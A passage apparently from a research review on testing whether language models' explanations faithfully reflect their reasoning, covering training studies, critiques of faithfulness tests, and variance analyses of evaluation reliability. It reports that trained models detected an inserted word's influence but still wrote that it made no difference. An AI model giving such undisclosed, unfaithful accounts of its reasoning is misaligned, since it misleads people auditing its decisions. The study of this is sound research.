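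The training also changed the answers the model had to explain. After the 13B model learned to name words, its accuracy fell from 82% to 60% on headlines and from 81% to 65% on sentence pairs, although Doi and colleagues say that accuracy didn't drop significantly. A less certain model may change its answer more readily when any word is blanked out. Blanking out a random word before and after training would show how much of the gain came from this effect. It can't explain all of the gain, because accuracy on tweets rose.

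Two later training studies also found only partial transfer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B for mentioning an inserted phrase exactly when it had changed the answer. The phrases were either random words or remarks such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The improvement carried over to new datasets, but hardly to the other kind of phrase. When Llama was trained on random words and tested on remarks, the correlation between influence and mention reached 0.178. Qwen showed no transfer from random words to remarks, and neither model showed transfer from remarks to random words.

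Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models got much better at this, but when asked to explain themselves, they often still wrote that the word had made no difference. Detecting an influence and disclosing it therefore seem to be separate skills. The paper gives identical scores for the two kinds of training on remarks (0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen), so one pair may be a copying error. The rewards also relied on each model's answers from before training, so part of the gain may come from its answers changing during training.

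Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to do well on one test of their chains of thought and measured how their scores on other tests changed. Among four tests that tamper with the reasoning, training for one improved another in 96 of 144 cases. About 72 would have improved by chance if training had no effect on the other tests. But training models to change their answer when the reasoning contains a mistake lowered their score in 8 of 12 cases on a test that rewards them for keeping their answer when the reasoning is reworded. A model that changes its answer more readily can gain on the first of these tests and lose on the second.

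Sun and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "not a monolithic objective", which seems right for these tests. The partial transfer suggests that the tests have something in common, but it could be how easily a model changes its answer.

### Are the tests suitable for language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue, in an opinion paper without experiments, that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. They argue that language models violate all three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had found behind such tests.

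One assumption is that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same input on different runs. This is a problem for tests that run the model only once on each input. If a model calls a review negative 80% of the time and positive 20% of the time, two runs on the unedited review will disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. An edit with no effect would then appear to change the answer 32% of the time. But researchers can measure this baseline by re-running the unedited review, and compare it with how often the answer changes after the edit.

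Another assumption is that a model treats similar inputs similarly if and only if its reasoning is similar. But language models can react to changes in spacing, capitals or punctuation, so an edited input might change the answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Comparing the results with those of random edits would help. Suppose that blanking out the words a model named in its explanation changes 40% of its answers, and blanking out the same number of random words changes 15%. Only the 25-point difference counts as evidence for the explanation. Testing several phrasings of the question would show how much the result depends on wording.

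The last assumption is that each part of the input contributes independently. When several phrases in a review are each enough for the answer, blanking out one has no effect, however many times the test is repeated. This problem applies directly to the training data of Doi and colleagues, who measured the influence of one word at a time. It applies less to the self-consistency check, which removes all the listed words together, and least to counterfactuals, where the model can rewrite as many words as it needs to. Even there, a changed answer shows only that the edit as a whole was enough to change it.

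Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that models have any access to the process behind their answers, since models generate explanations the same way they generate answers. This is harder to accept as a general claim, because in Mayne and colleagues' experiments a model's own explanations had a slight advantage over another model's, although this might have come from consistent habits rather than such access.

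Herrewijnen and colleagues propose asking whether explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to a doctor. The doctor can judge these arguments on their merits, so it matters less whether they caused the model's own answer. But someone auditing an automated decision needs to know what caused it. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so actionability can't replace faithfulness. Researchers still have to test explanations, though they can use the intended use to decide which test matters.

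### A study that could decide

To choose between the three answers, researchers would have to test many models on many tasks, using several paraphrases of each prompt and several faithfulness tests, and run every combination more than once. They could then calculate how much of the variance in the scores comes from the model and how much from its interactions with the other factors.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, analyzed models' preferences in a similar way. Eight models gave their preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, through five prompt formats with five runs each. Hung found that 87.6% of the variance specific to individual models changed with the format. The same analysis of simulated data with no format effect gave an average of 27.8%, so the method alone can't explain the result. Hung left three models out of the main analysis because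 too many of their answers were unusable.

Adding formats would have helped Hung much more than adding runs. The generalisability coefficient estimates what share of the variance between measured profiles would persist with new formats and runs. It was 0.35 in Hung's study. Doubling the runs would raise it to 0.38, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. The number of models also matters. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a coefficient of 0.25 for safety scores from five models, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88, which rules out very little.

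For faithfulness, the coefficient could take this form, where V stands for variance and n for the number of tasks, wordings, tests or runs:

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n(tasks) + V(model × wording)/n(wordings) + V(model × test)/n(tests) + V(runs)/n(all combinations)]

The average effect of a task doesn't appear because a hard task that lowers every score equally leaves the order of the models unchanged. Here are three invented results for a study with 10 tasks, 5 wordings, 3 tests and 5 runs, leaving out more complicated interactions:

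| Share of variance | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Task, wording and test by themselves | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Model × task | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Model × wording | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Model × test | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Variation between runs | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **G across all tasks** | **0.92** | **0.39** | **0.25** |
| **G for one named task** | **0.95** | **0.95** | **0.51** |

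If we care about only one particular task, the interaction between model and task is part of what we want to measure, so it moves to the numerator.

Result A would support the view that faithfulness is a general capacity, because the same models do well in nearly every case. Result B would support the view that it is a property of a model in a particular use. Models could then be ranked reliably for one task, across wordings and tests, but not in general. In result C, even the ranking for one task depends heavily on how faithfulness is measured. For capable models, current evidence seems closest to B or C, because results so far have depended heavily on the task and the test but little on the wording.

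The shares would also depend on which models the researchers included. A study with models from 1 to 70 billion parameters could produce result A just because the smallest ones fail everything. Comparing models that someone might realistically choose between would give a more useful answer.

Even result A would only establish reliability. A model that readily answers "unknown" could score higher than the others on every word-blanking task without its explanations being any more faithful. To check validity, the study could include models edited so that the reason for an answer is known, as Zaman and Srivastava did, and test whether explanations that give that reason score higher.
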